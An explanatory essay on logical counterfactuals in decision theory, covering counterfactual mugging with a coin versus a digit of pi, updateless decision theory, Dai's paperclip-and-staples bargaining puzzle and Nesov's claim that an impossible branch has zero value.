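# Logical counterfactuals and the claim that a non-actual branch has zero value

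## What is counterfactual mugging, and what changes when the coin is a digit of pi?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given an agent's goals and beliefs. A predictor asks the agent for a small sum of money. The only reason to pay is that the predictor would have given the agent a large reward if a coin had landed the other way. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the later work on it appeared. In September that year, Nesov posed it again with a digit of pi in place of the coin. A coin could have landed differently, but it is much less clear in what sense a digit of pi could have been different, and one can accept the case for paying in the coin version and still refuse to pay in the pi version.

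### The coin

The predictor, Omega, is always honest and can work out what the agent would do even in situations that never arise. Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin came up tails, it is asking for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails.

Nesov rules out several ways to avoid the dilemma. The agent knew nothing of the arrangement until after the toss. Omega will never come back, so there is no reputation to build, and paying changes nothing else in the world. Nesov also specifies that the coin is deterministic and falls the same way in almost all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. A random toss might produce heads in some worlds and tails in others, so that the $100 could buy a reward for someone real.

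There are two branches here, a branch being one of the ways a described situation could go: heads, with its possible reward, and tails, with its request. It helps to state the agent's options as policies. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe, and since Omega asks for nothing on heads, only the response to tails distinguishes one policy from another. To evaluate a policy, the agent multiplies the utility of each branch (how good it is for the agent, here simply the dollars gained or lost) by a weight and adds up the results. The weights that the agent gives the branches before it observes or calculates anything make up its prior. For a fair coin they are 0.5 and 0.5, so the paying policy is worth

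0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

and the refusing policy is worth 0, because no money moves in either branch.

Then the agent hears that the coin came up tails. Ordinarily, the agent would update by Bayes' theorem, setting the weight of every branch the news rules out to 0 and scaling up the others until they sum to 1. Heads now has weight 0 and tails has weight 1, so paying is worth 0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = −100, against 0 for keeping the money. The calculations before and after the update are both correct, but they use different weights, and the disagreement is about which weights should govern the choice. With a fair coin, any reward above $100 produces the same disagreement.

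Commenters on Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay. One asked the others to imagine Omega apologizing that it would have given them $10,000, but they had refused to pay $100 when it simulated asking them. The commenter argued that anyone told this would wish they were the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person means paying when the coin comes up tails. Another objected that this is a different situation, because in Nesov's problem the agent already knows it has lost the toss, and handing over $100 does not raise its chance of getting $10,000.

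Whether paying is the better policy also depends on the prior probability of meeting other predictors. A commenter invented No-mega, an equally trustworthy predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's payoffs, the paying policy is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and the refusing policy 10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The natural reply, that Omega has appeared and No-mega has not, requires updating on Omega's arrival, and another commenter wondered how an agent could do that and then decline to update on the coin. Nesov's calculation takes Omega's offer as given and applies the prior only to the coin.

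### Choosing a policy before looking

An agent that knew about the game in advance could secure the $4,950 by precommitting, or binding itself beforehand, to pay. In Nesov's example, the agent signs a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request for the $100. On tails, paying then costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even an agent that updates will pay. The agent in the problem never had the chance to sign such a contract, which raises the question of whether it should still pay, as it would have committed to do.

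On the two best-known theories of rational choice, it should not. In causal decision theory the value of an act depends on what the act would cause, and in evidential decision theory on what the act would be evidence for, a contrast that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* draws at the outset. An agent that follows either theory refuses Omega, because by the time it chooses it has updated on tails, and paying then neither causes nor indicates any gain. (This assumes that the agent does not suspect that it is itself the simulation inside Omega's prediction.)

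Yet the same agent would have agreed to pay if asked early enough, as abramdemski and JoshuaFox point out in *Updateless Decision Theory*. An evidential agent would agree at any time before it learns the result, as long as it thinks its choice correlates with Omega's prediction. A causal agent has to commit before Omega takes the scan used for the prediction, since nothing the agent does afterwards can change the scan. Both agents would agree to pay beforehand but refuse later, so each has a reason to replace its decision rule while it still can. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would not choose to replace it, so neither evidential nor causal decision theory is reflectively consistent here.

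Wei Dai proposed a rule without this conflict in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that runs the agent's program or contains something that depends on its output, such as Omega's prediction. When the agent receives an input, it considers how the larger program would turn out under each answer its own program could give to that input. It never sets the weights of the other branches to 0. In Dai's worked version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts reliably, paying leaves the agent with $0 in the branch where Omega asks and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 in both. The difference is again $4,950.

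Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and keeps to it whatever it observes. Dai's first version still picked one action at a time, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the change to whole policies to February 2010. An example from abramdemski and JoshuaFox shows why the change mattered. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other face. An agent that optimises each choice separately may take $10 if it expects that it would have chosen $10 on seeing the other face. An agent that compares whole policies takes $20 whichever face it sees. Let U be utility and o the observation. An updating evidential agent picks the action a with the highest expected value E[U | a, o].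 An updateless agent picks the policy π with the highest E[U | π] and then does whatever π prescribes for o.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general reason for choosing this way. "Do whatever looks best after updating" is itself a policy, so an agent that chooses among policies can always copy an agent that updates, whereas the updating agent cannot always copy it. Choosing among policies therefore never does worse in expectation. But that expectation is calculated from the prior, and an agent that has seen tails may ask why the prior should still matter to it.

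Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a "cohesive" decision theory that closely resembles Dai's rule, and offers a reply to that complaint. Under this theory, an agent performs the act to which it would have bound itself, judging by its initial credences (its degrees of belief at the start). An objector might say that a reasonable agent would go by its current credences instead. Meacham answers that if "reasonable" simply means "best by current credences", the objector has assumed the conclusion. That is fair, but a defence that measures success by the prior has a similar problem, because it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the prior still counts.

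*Embedded Agency* (2019) poses an equivalent problem as a card game, with no need for a visitor with strange powers. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who is very good at predicting how she plays. The more confident Bob is that the card is high, the more money Alice loses. If her card is low, she saves money by showing it. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, and under the game's payoffs she loses less on average by never showing anything. Keeping a low card hidden is her equivalent of paying Omega, because she loses money in the case she is in for the sake of a case she is not in.

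### A digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin toss with a logical coin, a mathematical fact used in place of a random event, and keeps the rest of the problem the same. Omega says it has just found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, which is true, and asks the agent for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid given an even digit. Nesov stipulates, in reply to a reader, that Omega's decision to play does not depend on the digit, so Omega did not pick an even one in order to collect money. The next digit is 5, so a game about that digit would have favored the agent.

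Nesov regards the two problems as essentially the same. People feel that a coin could land either way but a logical truth could not, and Nesov thinks the new version exposes this feeling as a mistake. Nesov therefore advises paying in both cases, but is less sure about humans, and admits to having changed position a couple of times, because a human brain may stop caring about the alternative once it has learned the fact. How Omega could establish what someone would do if a digit were different is a separate puzzle.

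A reader asked whether Nesov would also pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0. The branch where 0 is odd is hard to take seriously, but 0 is even just as necessarily as the 10,000th digit of pi is. One difference is that the agent already knows 0 is even, whereas very few people could give the digit without looking it up or calculating it.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that follows from what one already accepts but has not worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a computer whose algorithm one knows but whose output one does not. If the output depends on a coin toss that one did not see, one has to look at the coin. If the computer calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, one could find the answer by reasoning alone, given enough time. Until then, it seems natural to give each answer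 a probability of one half, as Bloom and Demski do in *Logical Uncertainty* for the googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros).

Ordinary probability theory does not allow that probability of one half. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The claim that the 10,000th digit of pi is even is true by mathematics alone, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. The claim about the digit must then also have probability 1, and the claim that the digit is odd must have probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues make this argument for another digit and trace awareness of the difficulty back at least to work by Good in 1950. The same argument applies to every theorem, so an agent that obeyed the laws of probability exactly would already know all theorems and would learn nothing from Omega's announcement about pi.

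A perfect Bayesian gives weight 1 to "even" and weight 0 to "odd", so the paying policy is worth 0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = −100 even before Omega speaks. An updateless agent with that prior therefore keeps its $100, whereas in the coin case the prior favoured paying and only the update favoured refusal. An agent that has not calculated the digit and divides its weight evenly values paying at 4,950, but only by giving half its weight to a mathematical falsehood. Dai's theory does not supply such weights. Dai called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem and provisionally assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would somehow deliver the agent's beliefs about mathematics.

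Even if the agent starts with those weights, it might not be justified in keeping them after it learns the digit. An opponent of paying can accept everything Nesov and Dai say about the coin and still hold that there is no branch in which the 10,000th digit is odd, so a reward that depends on an odd digit is worth nothing. The case for paying may therefore not carry over from the coin to the digit of pi.

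## What does it mean to say that the other branch has zero value?

The claim that the non-actual branch has zero value comes from Nesov's comments on Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (March 2012), another puzzle about a digit of pi. Nesov had argued in 2009 for paying in the pi version of the mugging. In Dai's puzzle, a second agent asks for control of a universe, whereas in the mugging Omega asks for $100.

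### Paperclips and staples

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary agent that values only the number of paperclips in existence, and a staples maximizer values only the number of staples. In Dai's problem, Omega tells a paperclip maximizer that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and the paperclip maximizer confirms this with its own calculator. Because the digit is odd, Omega has made a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and has put the paperclip maximizer in charge of it. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that can yield either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and would have put a staples maximizer in charge.

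In both branches, the agent in charge has a universe that is much better at making what the other agent wants. A staples maximizer now comes and asks for control. Before the paperclip maximizer knew the digit, it argues, the two of them would have wanted a deal in which whoever ended up in charge handed control to the other. The possible results are:

| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|
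| The agent in charge keeps control | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10¹⁰ staples |
| The agent in charge hands over control | 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

Suppose the paperclip maximizer gives each branch a weight of one half. In paperclips, the two policies are then worth

handing over: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹

keeping control: ½ × 10¹⁰ + ½ × 0 = 5 × 10⁹

The deal is ten billion times better, and the figures are the same for the staples maximizer, counted in staples. If the even branch has weight 0 and the odd branch has weight 1, handing over control is worth 0 paperclips and keeping it is worth 10¹⁰. One commenter asked how an agent that wants only paperclips could conclude that a staples maximizer should be in charge. The only reason would be the 10²⁰ paperclips in the even branch, so the answer depends entirely on that branch's weight.

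The 10¹⁰ paperclips correspond to the $100 in the mugging, and the 10²⁰ paperclips to the $10,000. But in the mugging an honest Omega pays the reward, whereas here the paperclip maximizer has to rely on what a staples maximizer would do in the even branch. When a reader asked whether the two agents would decide alike, another participant took this to be implied, since there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm. Without that assumption, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects. If the branches are equally weighted, the best outcome for the paperclip maximizer is to keep control in the odd branch while the staples maximizer gives up control in the even one. That would be worth 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ paperclips, slightly more than the deal. If both agents keep control, each gets only 5 × 10⁹.

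Dai does not say which agent is right, and finds a difficulty with either answer. If the staples maximizer is right, agents should apparently keep any deal they would have made if they had not known certain logical facts, but it is unclear which facts they should pretend not to know. Dai asks what deal the agent would have made if it had not known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximizer is wrong, perhaps the agent should also turn down the deal before it has calculated the digit, even though the deal then looks ten billion times better than the alternative.

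Dai's practical example is two people negotiating over the goals of an AI they are building together. They do not yet know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will pursue each person's goals, and Dai counts these as logical facts. They could settle now on a weighted average of their utility functions, with weights that will probably look wrong once they know more. Or they could give the AI both utility functions and let it set the weights later by a formal bargaining rule. Waiting lets them use better information, but they may learn that one of them has nothing left to bargain with, as happens to the staples maximizer. A commenter saw a similar choice for a single person with conflicting values, who might do well to leave the conflict unresolved until they know more.

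### Why Nesov would keep control

Nesov first answered Dai that the paperclip maximizer should keep the universe. His argument starts with why an agent should pay in the coin version of the mugging. An agent that hears of the game only after the toss cannot precommit in time, and even an agent that can precommit has to plan for everything it might observe. Timeless decision theory, a relative of the updateless theory, removes the need to precommit. In Nesov's description, all instances of an agent with the same knowledge decide together, but only in worlds that the agent's observations still allow. The agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails are never in the same world, so the theory cannot coordinate them.

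Updateless agents can coordinate across such branches. They first set aside whatever only one of them knows, which in the coin version is the result of the toss. Both would reach the same conclusion from the remaining knowledge, so they can settle on one policy. Each agent then looks at what it had set aside and does what the policy prescribes for that case. The agent that sees tails pays, because paying was the better policy given the knowledge they shared.

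These agents need a state of knowledge that they share when they decide, and Nesov points out that this may differ from the state they would have shared earlier. A precommitment can draw only on what the agent knew when it made it. Agents that coordinate in the present can use anything that all of them can work out, and Nesov assumes that they can all make the same purely logical inferences. They therefore share the millionth digit of pi, which each can calculate, but not the result of a coin toss, because one has seen heads and the other tails. So the paperclip maximizer has no reason to ignore the digit.

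Nesov concludes that, since both players know the digit is odd, their joint policy should favour the world where the paperclip maximizer is in charge, because that is the world an odd digit permits. Nesov is willing to assume that the other player exists in some abstract sense, with measure (weight) 0. But that player has nothing of value to offer, so the paperclip maximizer should "take the whole pie". Nesov is describing a bargain, since a joint policy that simply maximized the total number of objects would choose the 10²⁰ staples.

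Nesov stated the general principle in a reply to Vladimir Slepnev, who had argued that an agent that did not yet know the digit would want its later self to pay. An agent may learn from an observation where it is without learning what exists. When a coin lands tails, both branches exist and have equal value, and the agent has found out which one it is in. Nesov contrasts this with learning an abstract fact, a logical or mathematical truth that is the same in every possible branch. The agent can learn from such a fact what exists, and in this case "the other logical counterfactual doesn't exist and has zero value". A logical counterfactual is usually a claim about what would be true if a logical or mathematical truth were false, but Nesov uses the term for the branch that such a claim describes. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, posted later the same month, Slepnev wrote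 that Nesov had an idea but "I can't parse it yet".

### The claim as a weighted sum

The calculations so far all have the same form. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ w(b) × U(π, b)

where the sum runs over the branches b, w(b) is the weight of a branch, and U(π, b) is the utility of that branch if the agent follows π. Decision rules can agree on this formula and on every utility in it, and still disagree about what may change the weights.

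An agent that updates in the ordinary way sets w(b) to 0 whenever it learns anything that rules out b. A completely updateless agent never changes its weights. Nesov proposes something in between. When the agent makes a locating observation, such as seeing that a coin has landed tails, it learns which branch or place it is in, but what there is doesn't change, and the agent leaves every weight as it was. When it learns an abstract fact, it sets the weight of any branch that contradicts that fact to 0. It may then scale up the other weights so that they again sum to 1, but this multiplies the value of every policy by the same number and cannot change which is best.

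In the pi mugging, where the digit is even, w(odd) becomes 0 and the agent refuses to pay. In the coin mugging, the weights stay at one half and the agent pays. Likewise, if a coin replaced the digit in the bargaining problem, the paperclip maximizer would hand over the universe after seeing how the coin had landed, for the sake of a branch it knew it was not in. Nesov accepts the whole updateless argument for paying when a coin determines the outcome and makes an exception only for mathematics, so this view differs from the familiar complaint that the agent has already lost the toss.

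With this exception, an agent that has calculated the digit chooses as a perfect Bayesian would have chosen from the start. A comment under Slepnev's post explains why updateless decision theory did not have to address this earlier. The theory typically assumes that the agent has computing power to spare, so the agent learns from observations only where it is among a fixed collection of worlds. But an agent that calculates the digit late learns something about the collection itself.

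The formula also shows an awkward feature of the problem, which is that "Omega is asking me for money" is both a locating observation and an abstract fact. Nesov at first suggested that an agent that does not know the digit could adopt a policy that depends on it, and let its later self look the digit up. A commenter called Tyrrell replied that the request already reveals the digit's parity, since the agent is asked only if the parity is unfavourable. The agent therefore only has to decide whether to pay if asked. Nesov accepted the correction and still thought that the agent should not pay, but saw that the correction raised a new problem for updateless decision theory, because being on one branch of a policy now affects what the other branches are worth.

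In the pi mugging, an agent that knows the digit is even values the policy of paying at −$100. By the same rule, it would have valued the policy at $10,000 if the digit had been odd and it had known that. Before it knows the digit, it values the policy at $4,950. In the coin version, Nesov's rule gives $4,950 in all three cases. The comment under Slepnev's post describes the conflict between these points of view in the pi version and offers no general way to balance them, though it leans towards not paying.

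### Probability, caring and undefined utility

"Zero value" could mean that the even branch in Dai's problem has zero probability, that the agent does not care about it at all, or that it has no defined utility. Nesov seems to mean that the branch has zero weight. Nesov describes the two branches of a coin toss as having equal value, but in the mugging their utilities differ, since one contains a loss and the other a possible gain. They do each have a weight of one half. The remark about a player with measure 0 also fits this reading. But a weight can stand for a probability or for a degree of caring, and setting it to 0 needs a different justification in each case.

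If the weight is a probability, it is 0 because the agent has calculated the digit and is certain that it is not even. This certainty cannot be the whole reason for ignoring the branch, because an agent that sees tails is just as certain that the coin did not land heads, and Nesov would still have it give the heads branch full weight. The claim needs the further premise that calculating something should change the weights but seeing something should not. Nesov supplies such a premise by saying that the impossible branch does not exist, which is a claim about what exists and not only about how confident the agent is.

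The probability of the other branch might also be slightly above 0, because calculators make mistakes. Let w be the weight that remains on the even branch. In the bargaining problem, handing over control is worth w × 10²⁰ paperclips and keeping it is worth (1 − w) × 10¹⁰, so handing over is better whenever w is above roughly one in ten billion. Even if the players' shared knowledge left only a one-in-a-billion chance that the digit was even, the paperclip maximizer would still do better to hand over control. In the pi mugging, the reward is only a hundred times the payment, so refusing is better once the weight of the impossible branch is below about 1%. With Dai's numbers, keeping control is better only if the agent is almost certain that the digit is odd, and a real agent might not be.

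How much an agent cares about a world does not have to depend on the evidence in this way. One commenter on Dai's post treats the prior as how much an agent wants good things to happen in each world. An agent that pays in the coin mugging is then trading utility between worlds that it cares about. In the 2009 post on the pi mugging, Nesov had observed that if the digit is odd, a direct prediction of the agent's actions cannot include its seeing an even digit. The commenter takes this to mean that Nesov gives zero weight to worlds where mathematics does not work sensibly. Another agent might care about such worlds, and the commenter thought it could reasonably give up control if it cared about the odd and even branches roughly equally and expected the staples maximizer to reciprocate. The commenter admitted that the idea felt "silly and wrong".

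If the weights are understood this way, the paperclip maximizer keeps the universe because of its preferences. The calculation shows which branch is impossible, but the decision also depends on the maximizer not caring about impossible branches. An agent that does care about them has made no mathematical mistake. Nesov's claim is then harder to refute but less general, because it gives agents with different preferences no reason to keep the universe.

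The third possibility takes literally the statement that the branch does not exist. If there is no such branch, there may be no fact about how many paperclips it contains, and U(π, even) has no value. This may sound like a stronger way of saying that the branch is worth nothing, but it does not lead to the same result. With a weight of one half on the even branch, the sum for handing over is

½ × 0 + ½ × (undefined)

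and the sum for keeping control is

½ × 10¹⁰ + ½ × (undefined)

Neither sum is a number, so the formula does not rank the policies. Concluding that the agent should keep control requires replacing "undefined" with 0, or at least with the same number in both sums. The branch's lack of a defined utility does not justify either replacement.

Classical logic leads to the same difficulty, because in it a contradiction implies everything. The digit is provably odd, so assuming that it is even contradicts what the agent can prove. From that assumption, the agent can validly derive that handing over control yields 10²⁰ paperclips, but also that it yields none, or seven. Every utility is derivable for every policy, so the logic gives no reason to choose 0 over any other value.

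Another option is to leave the even branch out of the sum and compare the policies only where their utilities are defined, which has the same effect as giving that branch weight 0. The paperclip maximizer would then keep control, since 10¹⁰ is more than 0, but this assumes what Nesov's claim was supposed to establish. Probability theory does allow a quantity to be undefined on a set of cases with probability 0, because those cases make no difference to the average. But the zero weight must first be justified by the branch's probability or the agent's preferences. Another comment in Dai's thread draws a more fitting conclusion from undefined utilities. Its author could not think of any sensible course of action if utility calculations across such worlds do not work.

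### One digit or many

Slepnev objected to Nesov that about half of all logical coins favour the agent, so an agent that always pays does better over a reasonable range of Omegas. Suppose that Omega plays the pi mugging once for each of 100 digits, half of them even. An agent that always pays loses 50 × $100 = $5,000 on the even digits and gains 50 × $10,000 = $500,000 on the odd ones. An agent that always refuses gets nothing. The $500,000 comes entirely from games in which the digit is actually odd, so this argument for paying does not require giving any weight to impossible branches.

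Nesov answered that such an agent is coordinating with the players of other games, and the thought experiment does not include those games. Taking the whole pie is the best way to deal with one particular pie, while dividing all possible pies at once is a different problem. Nesov thought it right to cooperate only to the extent that one cannot isolate the game from its other instances, and that the problem should then state its real scope. Slepnev agreed.

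One reader similarly proposed that the paperclip maximizer should cooperate if Omega had used a quantum coin to choose which of the first 84 digits to check, because there would then be real branches with other digits. Another, commenting on Slepnev's post, argued that the paperclip maximizer should give up control for a reason unconnected with logical uncertainty. If vast numbers of parallel universes contain games of this kind, the roles would be reversed in about half of them. These arguments limit how often Nesov's claim applies in practice, since an agent that meets one such game may well have reason to expect others. They do not show that the claim is false for an isolated game about one fixed digit.

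### Nesov's second thoughts

Nesov became less confident about that isolated game after Dai asked about an agent that has heard the rules but cannot yet calculate the digit, and can turn itself into one that will hand over control. If the agent gives both branches equal weight, accepting the change seems right, and Dai wanted to know what was wrong with that reasoning. Nesov first questioned the details of the set-up, then admitted to being confused and no longer knowing the correct decision.

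Nesov was troubled that learning the digit makes both agents' prospects far worse, whichever way it turns out. While neither knows which of them will end up in charge, each can expect 5 × 10¹⁹ of what it wants if both agree to cooperate. Once they know the digit, the agent in charge can choose only between 0 and 10¹⁰, and the other gets 0 and has nothing to bargain with. Nesov thought that this could not be right and that there ought to be some way to make the 10²⁰ accessible.

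Nesov then suggested that the game might involve four agents instead of two: a possible winner and loser, and an impossible pair from the branch where the digit is even. The impossible agents would know that they were impossible, but Nesov did not think this would prevent them from reasoning. The analogy is to a theory that adds to the standard axioms of arithmetic the statement that those axioms are inconsistent. Such a theory in effect asserts that it contains a contradiction, but if arithmetic is consistent, nobody can derive one from it. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can calculate the digit and refute the statement that it is even.

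If the impossible pair counts, Nesov's original argument fails at its most important step. In that argument, the paperclip maximizer could use the digit because all the coordinating agents knew it. Four agents split between an odd and an even branch do not share knowledge of the digit, so they would have to ignore it, as the agents in the coin mugging ignore the result of the toss, and they would choose the deal. Whether the digit is shared knowledge depends on whether the agents in the impossible branch count, and someone who leaves them out has already assumed that their branch does not matter.

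After Nesov admitted to being confused, Dai reported similar confusion. In a further comment, Nesov returned to the view that the paperclip maximizer should keep control, arguing that only the winner can provide the 10²⁰ and only the loser can receive it. A winner that does not know it has won might cooperate in case it is the loser, but an informed winner has no such motive, and the loser has no leverage over it. Calculating the digit strengthens the winner and weakens the loser, so on this account the loss of the larger prize is unsurprising. Nesov later edited the comment to withdraw this answer too.

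## Does a mathematical fact tell you what exists, while a coin toss only tells you where you are?

Nesov's claim about the impossible branch depends on a difference between working out arithmetic and seeing how a coin landed. Both remove uncertainty, and they may feel the same to the agent. One commenter in the 2012 discussion imagined a safe that contains an ordinary fact about the world and has a combination that anyone can find by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the answer to the problem. The commenter thought this method could generally convert one kind of ignorance into the other, and saw no reason in principle to treat them differently.

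### Calculators and boxes

Another participant answered by separating three kinds of uncertainty. An agent can have logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what all the possible worlds it considers are like, or uncertainty about where it is among them.

Suppose every world contains a calculator and a closed box, which is full in some worlds and empty in others. An agent that opens its box and finds it empty learns that it is in one of the empty-box worlds, but the collection of worlds stays the same. If the agent instead asks its calculator whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even and reads "odd", it learns what every working calculator in every world would display. The participant therefore put logical uncertainty closer to uncertainty about the state of the collection than to uncertainty about location. In the safe example, finding the combination is like using the calculator, and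 looking inside is like opening the box.

The participant added that there is no clear dividing line. Whether an observation resembles a calculator depends on which worlds the agent includes and how it weights them. If a calculator is wrong one time in ten, it shows the right answer in nine tenths of the worlds, so its display is evidence partly about the digit and partly about whether the agent is in a world where the calculator is wrong.

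Updateless decision theory can nevertheless treat every observation, even the calculator's answer, as evidence only about where the agent is, because it assumes the agent has ample computing power. Such an agent can calculate the digit itself, so it already knows in which worlds a calculator would display "odd", and it learns from the display only whether it is in one of them. The participant called this the theory's secret weapon. Strangely arranged observations cannot mislead the agent about what the worlds are like, because it never uses observations to find that out.

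An agent with limited computing power has to rely on calculators, or on Omega, for things it cannot work out, and Omega's request then causes the trouble that Nesov conceded to Tyrrell. In the coin mugging, the collection of worlds contains both a world where Omega asks for $100 and a world where it may give $10,000, whichever one the agent is in. In the pi mugging, the collection contains only one of these kinds of world, and the agent learns which from the request. So by the time the policy requires it to pay, the agent has learned that the part of the policy meant to earn the $10,000 applies nowhere.

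The participant compared this to anthropic reasoning, which treats the existence of an observer as evidence about the world as a whole. They also compared it to uncertainty about one's own values, because removing worlds from the sum changes what the agent is maximizing, much as a new utility function would.

One suggested repair is for the agent to use the logical part of an observation to correct its list of worlds, then pass the corrected list to a fresh copy of the decision procedure, which treats it as fixed. This amounts to Nesov's rule carried out in steps, and it gives a definite answer in the pi mugging, which is to refuse. But before shortening its list, the agent expected to gain $4,950 from paying, and the repair gives it no reason to hand the decision to a copy that will refuse.

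### Beliefs about one's own place

The idea that you can learn where you are without learning what exists has a longer history in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces it with an example from John Perry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart only when he came to believe that he himself was making one.

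David Lewis imagines two gods who know everything about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If they found out, they would know more than before, but nothing new about what the world contains.

Philosophers often represent such beliefs with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one individual at one time marked in it, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. An ordinary belief rules out whole worlds, whereas a self-locating belief can rule out some positions within a single world. The gods are certain which world they are in but uncertain of their position in it.

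On this account, someone who learns that a coin landed tails usually learns what the world is like, not where they are in it, because "the coin landed tails" is true or false of a whole world. Learning the result resembles Perry's discovery only if heads and tails both occur somewhere in a larger reality and the agent is asking which part of it they are in. Lewis thought both do occur, because he held that every possible world is as real as this one and that people call this one "actual" only because they are in it. Few philosophers have agreed with him.

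A digit of pi fits the account even less well. If a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, every mathematical truth is the same proposition, the set of all possible worlds. Learning that the millionth digit is odd then rules out no world and no position within a world, and the two gods already know it by stipulation. This supports Nesov in that no possible world has an even millionth digit. But the account gives no way to describe what the agent gains by doing the calculation. At most, the agent discovers that some of the worlds it had been considering were never possible.

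### If there is only one world

Suppose there is only one world, and Omega's coin landed tails in it. An agent who learns the result then learns what exists, namely a request for $100 and no reward anywhere. In that case, the coin and a digit of pi seem to provide the same kind of information, and if the digit justifies refusing to pay, so does the coin.

Nesov's set-up is open to this objection because *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out the coin landing heads in any appreciable share of real worlds. Yet in 2012 Nesov said that both branches of a coin toss exist. Both statements can be true only if "exist" means something weaker than being physically real, perhaps being one of the consistent possibilities the agent gives weight to. An objector can then ask why a branch the agent knows is unreal should keep its weight merely because it is consistent.

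Commenters discussed this question under *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified mathematical version of updateless decision theory. One described an agent that cares only about outcomes in its own world. Such an agent refuses when Omega asks it for money, and the commenter thought this could be perfectly reasonable given what the agent values. The commenter added that caring only about "our" world begins to look parochial if all possible worlds are real or the many-worlds interpretation is right. Whether the other worlds exist would then matter to the decision.

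The post's author agreed that a decision theory should not dictate what an agent values, but doubted that the intuition against paying really comes from such values. One can imitate updating by assigning the same fixed utility to every outcome that the deciding agent is not there to experience. In the mugging, this gives the same answer as updating. But in problems where the agent's choice determines whether it will be there at all, the choice can depend on how large that fixed utility is. Ordinary updating has no such number, so caring only about one's own world is not the same as updating.

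A better reply to the single-world objection is that an agent can profit from giving weight to the other result even if only one world is real. One LessWrong commenter described a symmetrical mugging in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that ignores the other result refuses on both heads and tails and gets nothing. An agent that gives it weight pays the $100 and ends up $9,900 better off either way. The commenter could not think of a case in which the agent that ignores the other result was certain to do better.

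A related argument keeps Nesov's original game and lets the agents bet on the coin beforehand. Suppose that an agent that will refuse Omega bets X dollars on heads, so that it wins X on heads and loses X on tails. An agent that will pay can bet X − 5,050 on heads instead, where a negative stake means a bet on tails. Its results are

heads: 10,000 + (X − 5,050) = X + 4,950

tails: −100 − (X − 5,050) = −X + 4,950

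It finishes $4,950 ahead of the other agent on either result. Another commenter objected that in the real problem nobody tells the agent about the game before the toss, so it cannot place such a bet.

The symmetrical mugging is a reply to the objection about the coin, but it is an equally good argument against refusing to pay over a digit. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whatever the parity of the digit, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other parity. An agent that gives no weight to the impossible branch refuses, and gets nothing because it would have refused on the other parity for the same reason. An agent that pays regardless makes $9,900 in the actual world. This assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would have done on the other parity, which is less obvious for a digit than for a coin. In both versions, the agent that pays actually receives the reward, whereas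 in Nesov's game the agent that has to pay never receives one.

It is also possible to keep a single world and make the agent uncertain about its place within it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this idea in Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers the agent a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, which contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque one. Suppose that the agent thinks there is a probability of one half that it is a simulation the predictor is running in order to decide whether to fill the box. Then taking only the opaque box is worth

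0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both, even for a causal decision theorist. For predictors whose behaviour depends smoothly on the agent's policy, Cooper and colleagues prove that a causal agent with suitable beliefs about its place can follow the policy that was best beforehand. In some cases where the dependence has sudden jumps, no reasonable beliefs of this kind will do.

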